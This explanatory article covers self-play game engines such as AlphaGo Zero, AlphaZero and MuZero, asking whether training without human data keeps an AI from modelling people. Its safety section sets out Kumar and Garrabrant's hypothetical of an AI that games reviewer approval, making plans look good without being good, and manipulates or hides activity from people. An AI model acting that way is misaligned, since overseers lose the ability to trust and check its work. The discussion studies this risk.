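# Self-play game engines trained without human data as tests of human-free training

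## Why anyone would train an AI without human data, and how self-play does it

A self-play game engine is a program that learns a game such as chess or Go by playing against copies of itself. Its designers supply the rules and a procedure for learning from results, but no games between people, opening books or expert ratings of positions. In late 2017, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced the two best-known engines of this kind, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. AlphaGo Zero learned Go, and AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with a single algorithm. Both play at a superhuman level. They are the clearest existing cases of human-free training, which uses no record of human behaviour (games, text, ratings, demonstrations) as data.

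DeepMind's motive was to build more capable AI. Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced the Go program in *AlphaGo Zero*, where they pointed out that human expertise can be expensive or unreliable, and doesn't exist for some problems. In the technical paper, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues added that there may be a limit to how good a program can become by copying experts. Some AI safety researchers are interested for a different reason, which is that a system trained without human data might learn nothing about people.

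### The safety argument

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urged safety researchers to put more work into advanced AI that does not model people. Kumar worked at DeepMind and Garrabrant at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their term "human model" broadly meant anything a system learns about what people want, approve of or do.

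Kumar and Garrabrant's first worry is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has learned about its reviewers. Suppose engineers ask a very capable AI to design a city's transit system, run it on invented city data, and find that the plans look good. If the system has learned about transport but nothing about its reviewers, the plans probably look good because they are good. If it has also learned what reviewers approve of, it may have made the plans look good without making them good, and the reviewers cannot easily tell. In an invented example, 10 plans in 100 are good and reviewers pass nine of those ten. If reviewers pass bad plans only by accident, 5% of the time, about two thirds of the plans that pass are good. If the system designs its plans to win approval and half the bad ones pass, the share falls to about one sixth. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies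 past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark less reliable evidence that the student knows the subject.

They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject bad plans, adjust the system and try again are selecting for plans that get past them. But this selection happens once per round of debugging, whereas a system that models its reviewers can apply it to every plan it considers.

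The second worry is manipulation, because a good psychological model of people makes it easier to hide an activity from them, find loopholes they overlooked or talk them into something. The third is error. Engineers might make a mistake in a system's objective, in the worst case flipping a sign so that the system pursues the opposite of what they intended. A flipped sign would make a puzzle solver fail at puzzles, but it would turn a detailed picture of human preferences into a detailed picture of what people least want. Kumar and Garrabrant's other concerns include that a sufficiently faithful simulation of a person might itself be able to suffer, and that a system that predicts agents might develop agent-like parts, though they think this last risk rises only a little.

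None of this is based on experiments, and they say that the arguments are not decisive. They also grant that a system without human models may be much harder to put to use. Of the three worries, manipulation is the easiest to examine in existing systems, because it depends on whether the system predicts what people will do.

Kumar and Garrabrant suggest keeping such predictions out by choosing the training environment. They think an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world, one that a program builds from rules, is "significantly less likely" to develop human models than an AI trained on human text and video. This is a one-sentence example of the general idea, which they qualify by noting that even an abstract puzzle carries some information about its designer.

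*Behaviorist genie*, an article on the explanatory site Arbital, describes a related but stricter proposal, in which designers prevent an AI from modelling minds in more detail than an approved list allows. They might build in a detector for problems that are turning into problems about minds, or limit by hand everything the system can do. Both methods need constant enforcement, which a procedurally generated world avoids by withholding information about people. A commenter on the Arbital article doubted that any of this makes the problem much easier, arguing that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause harm some other way. That seems a good reason not to rely on ignorance of people as the only safeguard, but it is a weaker objection to Kumar and Garrabrant, who want only to lower a risk.

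A board game is a small version of their generated world, since its rules produce every position the engine encounters. People invented the game and chose the network and learning procedure, so the design still includes some human input.

### The AlphaZero training loop

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position *s*, the network's policy head outputs a list of probabilities **p**, one for each legal move. Its value head outputs a number *v* between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), explores possible continuations before each move and runs the network on the positions it reaches.

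Training begins with the network's weights, θ, set at random, so its first outputs are meaningless. The program plays a game against itself and runs a search before every move. Each search consists of many simulations, each of which is a walk down the tree of possible moves. At every step, the walk takes the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of the network's estimates for the positions the search has reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy head's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus therefore steers the search towards moves with a high P and shrinks as visits to them increase. When the walk reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the averages along the path.

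After the last simulation, the visit counts at the top of the tree become a second list of probabilities, **π**. The program picks its move at random in proportion to them, which keeps the games varied. It goes on like this for both sides until the rules end the game and settle the result *z*. For each position in the game it then stores three things: the position, the search probabilities **π**, and *z* as seen by the player who was to move. Finally, gradient descent (a method that changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces an error) adjusts θ to lower the loss

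$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the value head's error in predicting the result. The second is small when the policy head gives high probability to the moves the search preferred. The third penalises large weights, in proportion to *c*, so that the network does not merely memorise its games. The updated network plays the next games, and the loop repeats.

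In this example, again with invented numbers, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The policy head gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the value head rates the position 0.1, slightly favourable. All the Q values start at zero, so the first simulation goes to A, which has the largest bonus. The network rates the resulting position −0.2 for this player, so A now scores −0.2 plus a halved bonus of 0.25, or 0.05 in total. B still scores 0.3, so the second simulation goes there. After 800 simulations, the search has visited A 80 times, B 600 times and C 120 times, which makes **π** equal to 0.10, 0.75 and 0.15. The program plays B and eventually wins, so *z* is +1.

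The value term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81. The policy term is 1.21, most of it from move B, to which the policy head gave a probability of only 0.3. Training raises the probability of B, lowers the probability of A and moves the estimate *v* towards 1. The policy term reaches its minimum, 0.73, when **p** equals **π**. The value estimate will not settle at 1, because the same position, or a very similar one, will turn up in games that end differently. If the player to move wins 60% of those games and loses the rest, the estimate with the smallest average squared error is 0.2.

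The loop improves the network because a search that looks ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training teaches the network to predict what the search found, so the next search starts from a better guess. At first, the only reliable information comes from the rules, which score finished games, so the network presumably learns about the ends of games first and earlier positions later. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report that the chess version used 800 simulations for each move, played 44 million games against itself and was trained with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each. This took nine hours on several thousand specialised chips.

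The same network also supplies the other side's moves, both on the board and in every continuation the engine explores. Silver and colleagues describe each search as a series of simulated games of self-play. AlphaZero therefore predicts its opponent's moves using itself as the model.

### Why the engine can ignore who is playing

Training only against itself mostly doesn't handicap AlphaZero against people in chess and Go, even though people play differently. This is because both games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and have full information, meaning that both players see everything.

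*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with a tiny game tree. In the version below, the first player goes left or right. The second player sees this, also goes left or right, and then gives the first player the number of points shown.

| First player's move | Second player replies left | Second player replies right |
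|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 8 |
| Right | 3 | 7 |

The first player can solve the game by working backwards. A second player who wants to minimize the first player's score replies left in either case, so the first player scores 1 by going left and 3 by going right. The first player therefore goes right and is guaranteed at least 3 points. If the second player replies right by mistake, the first player scores 7. An opponent's mistake can only help the first player, who does not need to foresee it.

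John von Neumann proved the general result, the minimax theorem, in 1928. Write σ for the first player's strategy, τ for the second player's, and E(σ, τ) for the result the first player can expect when the two meet. The theorem, which *Approximate exploitability* (2020) uses to define the value of a game, is then

$$\max_{\sigma}\,\min_{\tau}\,E(\sigma,\tau) \;=\; \min_{\tau}\,\max_{\sigma}\,E(\sigma,\tau) \;=\; v^*$$

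The left side is the most the first player can guarantee against any opponent. The middle is the least the second player can hold the first player to. The two are equal, and this number, *v\**, is the value of the game, which is 3 in the example. A strategy that earns at least *v\** on average against every possible opponent is equilibrium play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that such strategies exist for chess and Go. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls equilibrium play "perfect defence". If chess is a draw with best play, as many players believe, an equilibrium player would never lose a game.

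Full information matters because it means the engine doesn't have to guess. A chess position contains everything relevant to the next move, no matter who played the moves that led to it. In poker, a player has to consider which cards the opponent might hold, and that depends on how the opponent has been betting and why.

The guarantee holds without any knowledge of the opponent, but such knowledge can still earn points. Suppose the first player knows that this opponent blunders nine times in ten by replying right. Going left then earns 7.3 points on average, while going right earns 6.6. Going left is the better choice whenever the opponent blunders more than two thirds of the time. An engine in self-play has little chance to gain this knowledge, because it plays only against a copy of itself that looks for the best reply.

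The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a trained engine reaches equilibrium play. AlphaZero only approximates it, because its network makes errors and its search visits a small fraction of the game tree. Researchers measure the shortfall as exploitability, the amount a strategy loses on average to an opponent designed to beat it, but finding that opponent is very hard in a game as large as Go.

The reasoning also fails once the players share a goal. Suppose both players in the table receive the points. The first player now goes left, expecting the partner to go right, which would give them each 8. If the partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result in the game. Carroll and colleagues conclude that self-play suits competition much better than cooperation with people.

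### Shared concepts, opponent models and human models

Reports that a self-play engine "understands" chess as people do, or "knows" what its opponent will do, can run together three different things.

A chess player can leave a pawn undefended as bait. An opponent who captures it loses the queen a few moves later, but if the opponent sees the danger and declines, the player who set the trap is left slightly worse off. An engine that judges this move well must have something like the concept of a trapped queen, which people also have. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) defines a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position, for instance 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. The paper studies AlphaZero because earlier networks with recognisable concepts had trained on material that people produced, so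 the concepts might have come from people. If a network that never saw a human game also has recognisable concepts, they more likely come from chess itself.

The engine also predicts how the other player, whoever that is, will reply to the bait. This prediction is its opponent model. AlphaZero's comes from its own policy head and search, and after enough training it will predict that the opponent declines.

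A human model would be a prediction that an ordinary club player takes the pawn seven times in ten. It describes how people in particular play, including their mistakes, rather than what the engine would do in their place. This is narrower than Kumar and Garrabrant's use of the term, but it is the part that manipulation requires. An engine without such a model rejects the bait as a slightly bad move, while an engine with one may set the trap to exploit a human weakness.

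Finding a human concept inside a self-play network is therefore no evidence that the network models humans. Nor does it make a human check less independent. An engine and a grandmaster may agree about king safety because each learned it from the game, just as two witnesses to the same accident will agree on much of it without having spoken to each other.

Three questions apply to any engine that learned without human data: whether it learns concepts that humans also have, whether it learns concepts that humans lack, and whether it has any model of an opponent, particularly a human one. The first two matter mainly for checking, since a reviewer can follow a plan built from familiar ideas but may not be able to follow one built from ideas that no person has. The third matters for manipulation, but knowing only that an engine models an opponent is of little use, because AlphaZero predicts an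 opponent at every step of its search and that opponent is a copy of AlphaZero.

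## AlphaGo Zero and the human input that remained

DeepMind's earlier Go programs all learned first from human games. The version that Silver and colleagues call AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Its policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. The program also used features of the position that its designers had chosen, and "rollouts", fast games played to the end to estimate who was winning.

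AlphaGo Zero trained without human games. Its network started from random weights and received only the stones on the board and their recent history. In three days it played 4.9 million games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for each move. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours. After 72 hours, DeepMind matched the two programs under the conditions of the Lee Sedol match, and AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0. It used four of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

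The 100–0 result proves that a program can reach superhuman Go without human games, but it is a poor measure of how much those games had helped or hindered, because DeepMind had also redesigned the network. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on one fixed set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, gained over 600 Elo points, and merging the separate policy and value networks gained around 600 more. A player with a 1,200-point lead would be expected to lose about one game in a thousand, so the new design alone could have produced the 100–0 score.

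### The same network trained on human games

For a fairer comparison, DeepMind trained a second network with the same architecture to predict the human player's move in each position of amateur games from KGS, an online Go server. The team then tested both kinds of network on a separate collection of professional games, counting a prediction as correct if the network gave the highest probability to the move the professional had played.

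| Network | Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The error is a mean squared error, scaled so that a network that always rated the game as even would score 0.25. According to one sentence in the manuscript, the human-trained network predicted results better, but the figures given here are from the manuscript's table.

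The network trained by self-play was worse at predicting professional moves than the one trained on human games, but much better at playing Go. Within 24 hours of training, the self-play program was beating the program that used the other network. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have learned a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

The two strategies still overlap a great deal. A Go position usually offers a couple of hundred legal moves, so random guesses would match the professional's move less than 1% of the time. The self-play network matched it about half the time without having seen a human game, presumably because strong players often find the same good move. That agreement is not evidence that the network models humans. The human-trained network matched 5.3 percentage points more of the moves, and this difference is a better candidate for such evidence because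 it may reflect human habits, fashions and common mistakes. It is only a rough measure, since the network was trained on amateur games and tested on professional ones. On unseen KGS games, the human-trained network predicted 60.4% of moves. Silver and colleagues give no figure for the self-play network on those games, where human mistakes are more frequent and the gap might well be wider.

The comparison also changes two things at once. The human-trained network copied individual human moves, while the self-play network learned from the stronger moves that its search found. The comparison therefore shows that self-play with search beats imitation, but not whether human games would be a useful starting point for self-play. AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, started from human games and then used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. It lost to the 40-block AlphaGo Zero by 89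 games to 11, but it also kept the hand-chosen features and rollouts, so this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games either.

A replication gives further evidence that a network can get stronger without playing more like people. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt AlphaZero for Go at Facebook and released the code, the trained networks and 20 million self-play games. The network's agreement with moves from 1,000 professional games levelled off at about 46% after 125,000 of the 1.5 million training updates, but its play kept improving long after that. It drew level with an earlier prototype after roughly a million updates and was winning 60% of games against it by the end. That prototype had beaten four of the world's top 30 professionals, 20 games to 0.

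### Corner sequences and ladders

Go games usually open in the corners, where professionals have worked out standard sequences called joseki. AlphaGo Zero found several of these for itself and later abandoned some. DeepMind recorded when each first appeared in its games. After 10 hours of training, the corner sequence it played most often was a weak one. By 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters a corner that the opponent has begun to claim. Professionals often play this too, but AlphaGo Zero later switched to a new variation. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American, for *AI versus AI*, that the program had come to prefer a series of joseki variants that nobody had known before.

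Silver and colleagues describe the program's general progress in similar terms. After three hours of training, it grabbed stones greedily, like a human beginner. At 19 hours its games showed the basics of influence, territory and keeping groups alive, and at 70 hours they were balanced contests with several fights at once. Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association wrote that its "opening choices and end-game methods have converged on ours", in a commentary quoted in the American Go E-Journal's *Self-taught AlphaGo Zero bests all previous versions in record time* (2017). These human judgments of the moves are good evidence that the program plays as if it had the concepts, but not of what the network computes.

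In Tian and colleagues' run, the network's middle game and endgame improved at almost the same rate, with the opening only slightly behind. They had expected it to learn endings first and openings last.

AlphaGo Zero departed most from the human order of learning with ladders. According to Silver and colleagues, it learned them much later than the rest of its basic Go knowledge. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to escape, and the first player threatens again from the other side, so the chase zigzags diagonally across the board. If the chase reaches the edge, the fleeing player loses the whole chain of stones, but a friendly stone on the path can save them. Human beginners learn to trace the diagonal by eye and look for such a stone.

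Tian and colleagues tested their program on 100 ladder positions throughout training. The error rate generally fell while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed fixed, rose after the team reduced the learning rate, and then fell again. The network was still making mistakes late in training. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations per move reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. Even in the 20–0 match against professionals, the program's estimate of its chances of winning sometimes dropped suddenly. Tian and colleagues attribute these drops to weaknesses such as ladders, though the professionals could not keep the advantage.

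Tian and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are badly suited to reading ladders and memorise particular cases instead. A convolutional network processes the board in small patches, 3 × 3 points in AlphaGo Zero, so each layer carries information only one point further, but a ladder can depend on a single stone 15 points away. The search helps little because it has to follow one line for dozens of moves before the outcome is clear. This explanation is plausible, but Tian and colleagues did not test it by training a different kind of network. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still gives ELF OpenGo's ladders as an example of the imperfections in engines trained without human data.

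A self-play network can share most human concepts and still be weak in one that people consider elementary. This makes the system harder to check, because brilliant openings don't show that it can read a ladder, as they would for a human professional.

### What "without human knowledge" left in

Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that AlphaGo Zero was given. The first item is the rules, which the search used to determine the legal moves, the position after each move and the winner. The second is Tromp-Taylor scoring, a formal method that gives a result for any final position. Human scoring conventions don't always do so, because they assume the players have settled the borders of their territory. The third is the shape of the input, a 19 × 19 grid like the board.

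The last item is that a Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, eight versions in all. DeepMind added these to the training data and had the search pick among them at random. It also always gave the network the position from the point of view of the player to move. DeepMind did remove a safeguard from all its previous programs, a ban on filling in one's own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones alive.

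This list covers only knowledge of Go. The residual network came from image recognition, and the tree search from earlier Go programs. The system also had many settings to choose, such as how strongly the search favours moves it has seldom tried. DeepMind tuned the search settings automatically to get the best self-play performance from a network trained in a preliminary run, and tuned them again before the 40-day run. Such settings can matter a lot. Tian and colleagues had to choose several that DeepMind's papers left out, including one that stops parallel searches from concentrating on the same line of play. With that setting at 1, their program won 78% of games against a copy set to 0.1 and 70% against a copy set to 5.

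DeepMind also used human games for measurement. It tested its networks' predictions on professional games, including when it compared the four designs, and used AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui to anchor its Elo ratings.

Finally, people designed Go, and one of its rules depends on how well people play it. White receives a bonus, usually 7.5 points, to compensate for moving second. Go associations have raised this bonus over the years because Black was winning too many games, so its size reflects the results of many human games. It may not suit engines equally well. When Tian and colleagues gave one side twice as much search as the other, that side won 80–90% of its games as White but only 55–75% as Black. They suggest that the bonus may put Black at a considerable disadvantage.

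### Marcus's objection and MuZero

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. The psychologist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that this was overstated. He writes the abilities of any agent, animal or artificial, as

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

where *a* stands for built-in algorithms, *r* for built-in ways of representing things, *k* for built-in knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and only a minimal *a*, perhaps a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

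AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of built-in algorithms (*a*), representational formats (*r*) and knowledge (*k*). DeepMind programmed in tree search, which contributed to both *a* and *r*. Convolution builds in the assumption that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears. DeepMind also built in the rules, the board and the treatment of symmetry. Marcus adds that the team, which included Fan Hui, knew Go very well. He also notes that it took human judgment to leave out the symmetry step for chess, where a rotated position is not equivalent.

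He contrasts this with DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games, which learned from the screen, the score and the joystick's possible moves, without rules or tree search. He suspects that the Atari system would have failed at Go, and infers that part of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from what DeepMind had built in. He also thinks it unlikely that DeepMind could remove more of this and still do as well.

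DeepMind soon took out part of it. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, an engine whose search does without a simulator of the game. It replaces the simulator with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (\mathbf{p}^k, v^k) = f(s^k)$$

The function *h* turns the positions seen so far, *o*, into a list of numbers, the hidden state *s*, which need not resemble a board. The function *g* takes a hidden state and a possible move *a* and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward *r*. The function *f* then supplies move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does. During training, the program takes a position from a stored game, runs the next five moves through *g*, and adjusts all three functions so that their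 predictions at each step match the rewards, the results and the move probabilities from the search.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the next position, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of a game. MuZero replaced each of these uses. Its function *g* works out the next position. The search considers illegal moves too, but the network quickly learns to give them almost no probability, because they never occur in the training games. The search can also continue past the end of a game, where the network learns to keep predicting the same result.

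MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, with a smaller network. At Go, its learned model still worked well when the search ran for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. MuZero also set a record across 57 Atari games, beating the previous best system in 42 of them. Marcus was therefore wrong to expect that removing more built-in knowledge would weaken performance, at least when that knowledge was the rules used in the search. He had also pointed out that AlphaZero could not learn the rules of a new game, but MuZero learned enough of a game's rules to plan its moves.

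The rest of his argument still holds. MuZero kept the tree search and the convolutional network, and took most of its settings for board games from AlphaZero. The program that ran the games still supplied the legal moves at the start of each search, and determined when a game was over and who had won. The design of the network's input also relied on knowledge of the rules. For chess, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave the network the last 100 positions so that it could predict draws correctly. They chose that number because chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

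One experiment in the MuZero paper supports Marcus more directly. On the Atari game *Ms. Pacman*, replacing MuZero's training method with one that uses no search made the system learn more slowly and end with a much lower score. No experiment in the paper removes both the search and the convolution from a board game, so the paper did not test whether a system with much less built in could learn Go.

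### Which leftovers could carry information about people

Marcus shows that these engines had a lot of human help. The safety proposal raises the narrower question of whether that help contained information about people, which it need not have. None of the built-in parts he lists for AlphaGo Zero describes how anyone thinks or behaves. He says other games, such as Diplomacy, would require theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want.

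A useful test is whether an input would have been different if people had played Go differently under the same rules. The legal moves, the grid, the symmetries of the board and the settings tuned on self-play results would all have been the same. Tree search and residual networks depend partly on human activity, since researchers kept the methods that worked against human opponents or on photographs people had taken, but both are general methods that contain almost no information about how people play Go.

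The bonus for White fails the test because it would be a different number if people had played differently. But it is only one number, and a network that never sees a human game cannot connect it with people or learn from it which mistakes they make.

The human games used for measurement are a more serious route for human influence. If DeepMind had kept whichever network best predicted professional moves, it would have selected for resemblance to people without training on any human games. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that their proposal cannot remove this kind of selection. There is some evidence that it did not happen here. Merging the policy and value networks slightly lowered accuracy in predicting professional moves, but DeepMind used the merged design, which played better.

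Such choices can also convey only a little information. Picking a setting from 100 candidate values conveys at most 6.6 bits, so 20 settings convey at most about 130 bits. A single human game of 200 moves, each chosen from around 250 legal ones, could contain up to 1,600 bits. A few bits would matter more if they selected among systems that already contained much information about people, such as networks trained on human text, but DeepMind was choosing among designs whose weights started at random.

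The objective is the remaining human input. In Go it is harmless because it records only who won. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) contrasts Go with a self-driving car, whose objective would have to include obeying the law and giving proper weight to human life. Such an objective contains information about what people want even if the training data contain none.

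## Human chess concepts found inside AlphaZero

Go professionals recognised many of their own ideas in AlphaGo Zero's games, but a program can play the same move as a human for a different reason. McGrath and colleagues looked directly for human chess concepts in the activations that AlphaZero's network computes from a position. Most of the team worked at DeepMind or Google Brain, and one member was Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007. They found many human concepts in the network, although it was trained without human games.

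"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" trained AlphaZero again from random weights for a million training steps and saved checkpoints along the way. The checkpoints let the researchers check whether the network had each human chess concept, when in training the concept appeared, and in which layer.

### How a linear probe works

McGrath and colleagues first needed many concepts that a computer could calculate for any position. Some came from Stockfish 8, a leading open-source chess engine. Its programmers had written formulas by hand to score material (the pieces each side has), mobility, king safety, threats and other features, and to combine these into a total score. The team wrote another 116 functions themselves, including whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen and whether they have a pawn pinned to the king (moving it would expose the king to attack). All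 of these are simplifications, so Stockfish's king-safety score, for example, only approximates what a grandmaster means by king safety.

The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human chess. For every position, the team calculated the value of each concept and recorded the network's activations at each layer. They trained each concept's probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on another 30,000. AlphaZero's weights stayed fixed throughout, so it learned nothing from the human games.

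AlphaZero's network has 20 residual blocks, which McGrath and colleagues count as layers. Write *z*⁰ for the input, *z*ᵈ for the activations at layer *d*, and *c*(*z*⁰) for the value of the concept. The probe *g* is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and training chooses the weights **w** and the constant *b* that minimise the average over all training positions of

$$\big(g_{\mathbf{w}}(z^d) - c(z^0)\big)^2 + \lambda\lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1, \qquad g_{\mathbf{w}}(z^d) = \mathbf{w}^{\top}z^d + b$$

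The first term is the probe's error. The second is λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. It pushes most of the weights to zero, so the probe is "sparse" and relies on relatively few activations. If a probe for material gave one activation a weight of 1.5 and ignored the rest, an activation of 2 would produce a prediction of 3, or three pawns ahead. For a yes-or-no concept, another function converts the probe's output to a value between 0 and 1.

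The score for a graded concept is r², the share of the concept's variation across the test positions that the probe predicts. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. For a yes-or-no concept, the score is the probe's accuracy, rescaled so that 50% counts as 0 and 100% as 1. An accuracy of 90% scores 0.8.

The probe has to be simple because every concept in the library is a function of the position, so a powerful enough probe could compute the concept from the board without any help from AlphaZero. The network's layers cannot add information about the position, but they can rearrange it so that a weighted sum is enough to extract the concept. A linear probe measures how much of this rearrangement the network has done.

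McGrath and colleagues used three controls. They trained the same probes on the raw input, because some concepts are easy to read from the board. A simple count of material, for instance, is a weighted sum of the pieces. They also probed the network before any training, since passing a position through many layers of random weights might make some concepts easier to read. Finally, they trained probes to predict random labels, to check whether the probes were finding patterns in noise. Those probes scored zero everywhere. When a concept scores high in the trained network and low in the first two controls, training must have caused the difference.

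### What the probes found

For many concepts, probe accuracy stayed low in every layer until around 32,000 training steps and then increased rapidly. In the trained network, accuracy rose from layer to layer until about the tenth and then levelled off. The probe for Stockfish's total score was most accurate at layer 10, after the full million steps.

A match on the total score is limited evidence of shared concepts, because Stockfish's formula and AlphaZero's value head both estimate who is winning. Two good estimates of the same quantity will be closely correlated even if the engines compute them differently. The narrower concepts are better evidence, because AlphaZero is not trained to report whether a pawn is pinned or a queen is under attack.

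Some concepts became harder to read as training went on. The score for Stockfish's threats formula rose, then fell as AlphaZero got stronger. After about 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score became harder to predict from the later layers. The network may have replaced Stockfish's versions of these concepts with better ones, or it may have kept the information in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A low score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, or show that the network lacks the concept.

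The largest errors reflect a difference in how the two engines score a position, which depends on how each one searches. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe for the total score was furthest from Stockfish's score. In 12 of them the probe's score was more favourable to White, and in all 12 Black's queen could be captured in an exchange of pieces. Stockfish's formula can ignore this because its search plays exchanges out before scoring the position. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so McGrath and colleagues suggest that its network has to look slightly ahead.

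Other researchers could not check these results on AlphaZero itself, because DeepMind has not released the network. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, repeated the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that volunteers train by self-play. They probed 12 checkpoints of a network with almost the same architecture as AlphaZero's for eight concepts, using random labels as a control. The results were very similar to AlphaZero's. The network first learned to represent whether its own king was in check, and soon afterwards whether either queen was under threat. The finding therefore doesn't depend on one company's training run, though Leela's design and training closely follow AlphaZero's.

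### The order in which AlphaZero learned

A probe reveals what information a layer contains. To find out which concepts go with AlphaZero's judgment of a position, McGrath and colleagues tried to predict the output of the value head from human concepts alone. They began with piece counts:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\big(w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q + b\big)$$

Each *d* is the difference between the two players' counts of one type of piece (pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen), and tanh maps the weighted total to between −1 and 1, the same range as the value head's output. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. After 128,000 steps, these values had settled close to the conventional ones of 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen.

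The team then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material and space (roughly, how much room a side has for its pieces) already helped predict AlphaZero's evaluation at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to contribute only after 8,000 steps, and their weights increased substantially from step 32,000 onward.

Kramnik had reached a similar view from the games before he saw any of these results. He studied matches between checkpoints from four stages of training. The 32,000-step version beat the 16,000-step version in all 100 of their games, and Kramnik thought the main difference was a solid grasp of what the pieces are worth. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. He attributed this mostly to a better understanding of king safety, since the weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks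 and overestimated its own. By 128,000 steps, AlphaZero could judge more accurately which attacks would succeed. It sometimes accepted pieces that the earlier version had sacrificed for an attack, defended well and won with the extra material.

This agreement is useful because Kramnik studied only moves, while the regressions used only numbers inside the network. But both approaches describe AlphaZero in human terms. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* argues that people who study the engine's games by hand see its knowledge through their own, which limits what they can discover.

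### Opening moves in training and in human history

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether there is a single natural way to learn chess. They compared the first moves that AlphaZero's policy head favoured during training with those in five centuries of recorded human games. Their measure was entropy, which is low when a player nearly always makes the same move and high when the choice is spread over many:

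$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of move *i*. White has 20 legal first moves, so a player who chose among them at random would have an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

| | Entropy of the first move | Equivalent number of equally likely moves |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, after 1 million steps (average of several runs) | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
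| Human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero came to favor fewer first moves as it trained, whereas human players have adopted a wider range over time. Nearly all of the early recorded human games begin with White moving the king's pawn two squares, and other first moves became popular only later. McGrath and colleagues describe these as two different paths to mastery but say the reason for the difference is unclear.

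Much of the difference between how AlphaZero's opening choices and human ones changed over time probably comes from their starting points. An untrained network spreads its choices almost evenly, so AlphaZero's entropy started near the maximum and could only fall. The human record starts with players who already had firm ideas about the opening, and it leaves out beginners who were still choosing moves at random. McGrath and colleagues similarly note that the archive reflects the collective knowledge of fairly expert players, while AlphaZero's record includes its games as a beginner. They also warn against reading too much into its final preferences, because self-play consists of quick games with added randomness to encourage exploration. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that people and networks learn chess differently.

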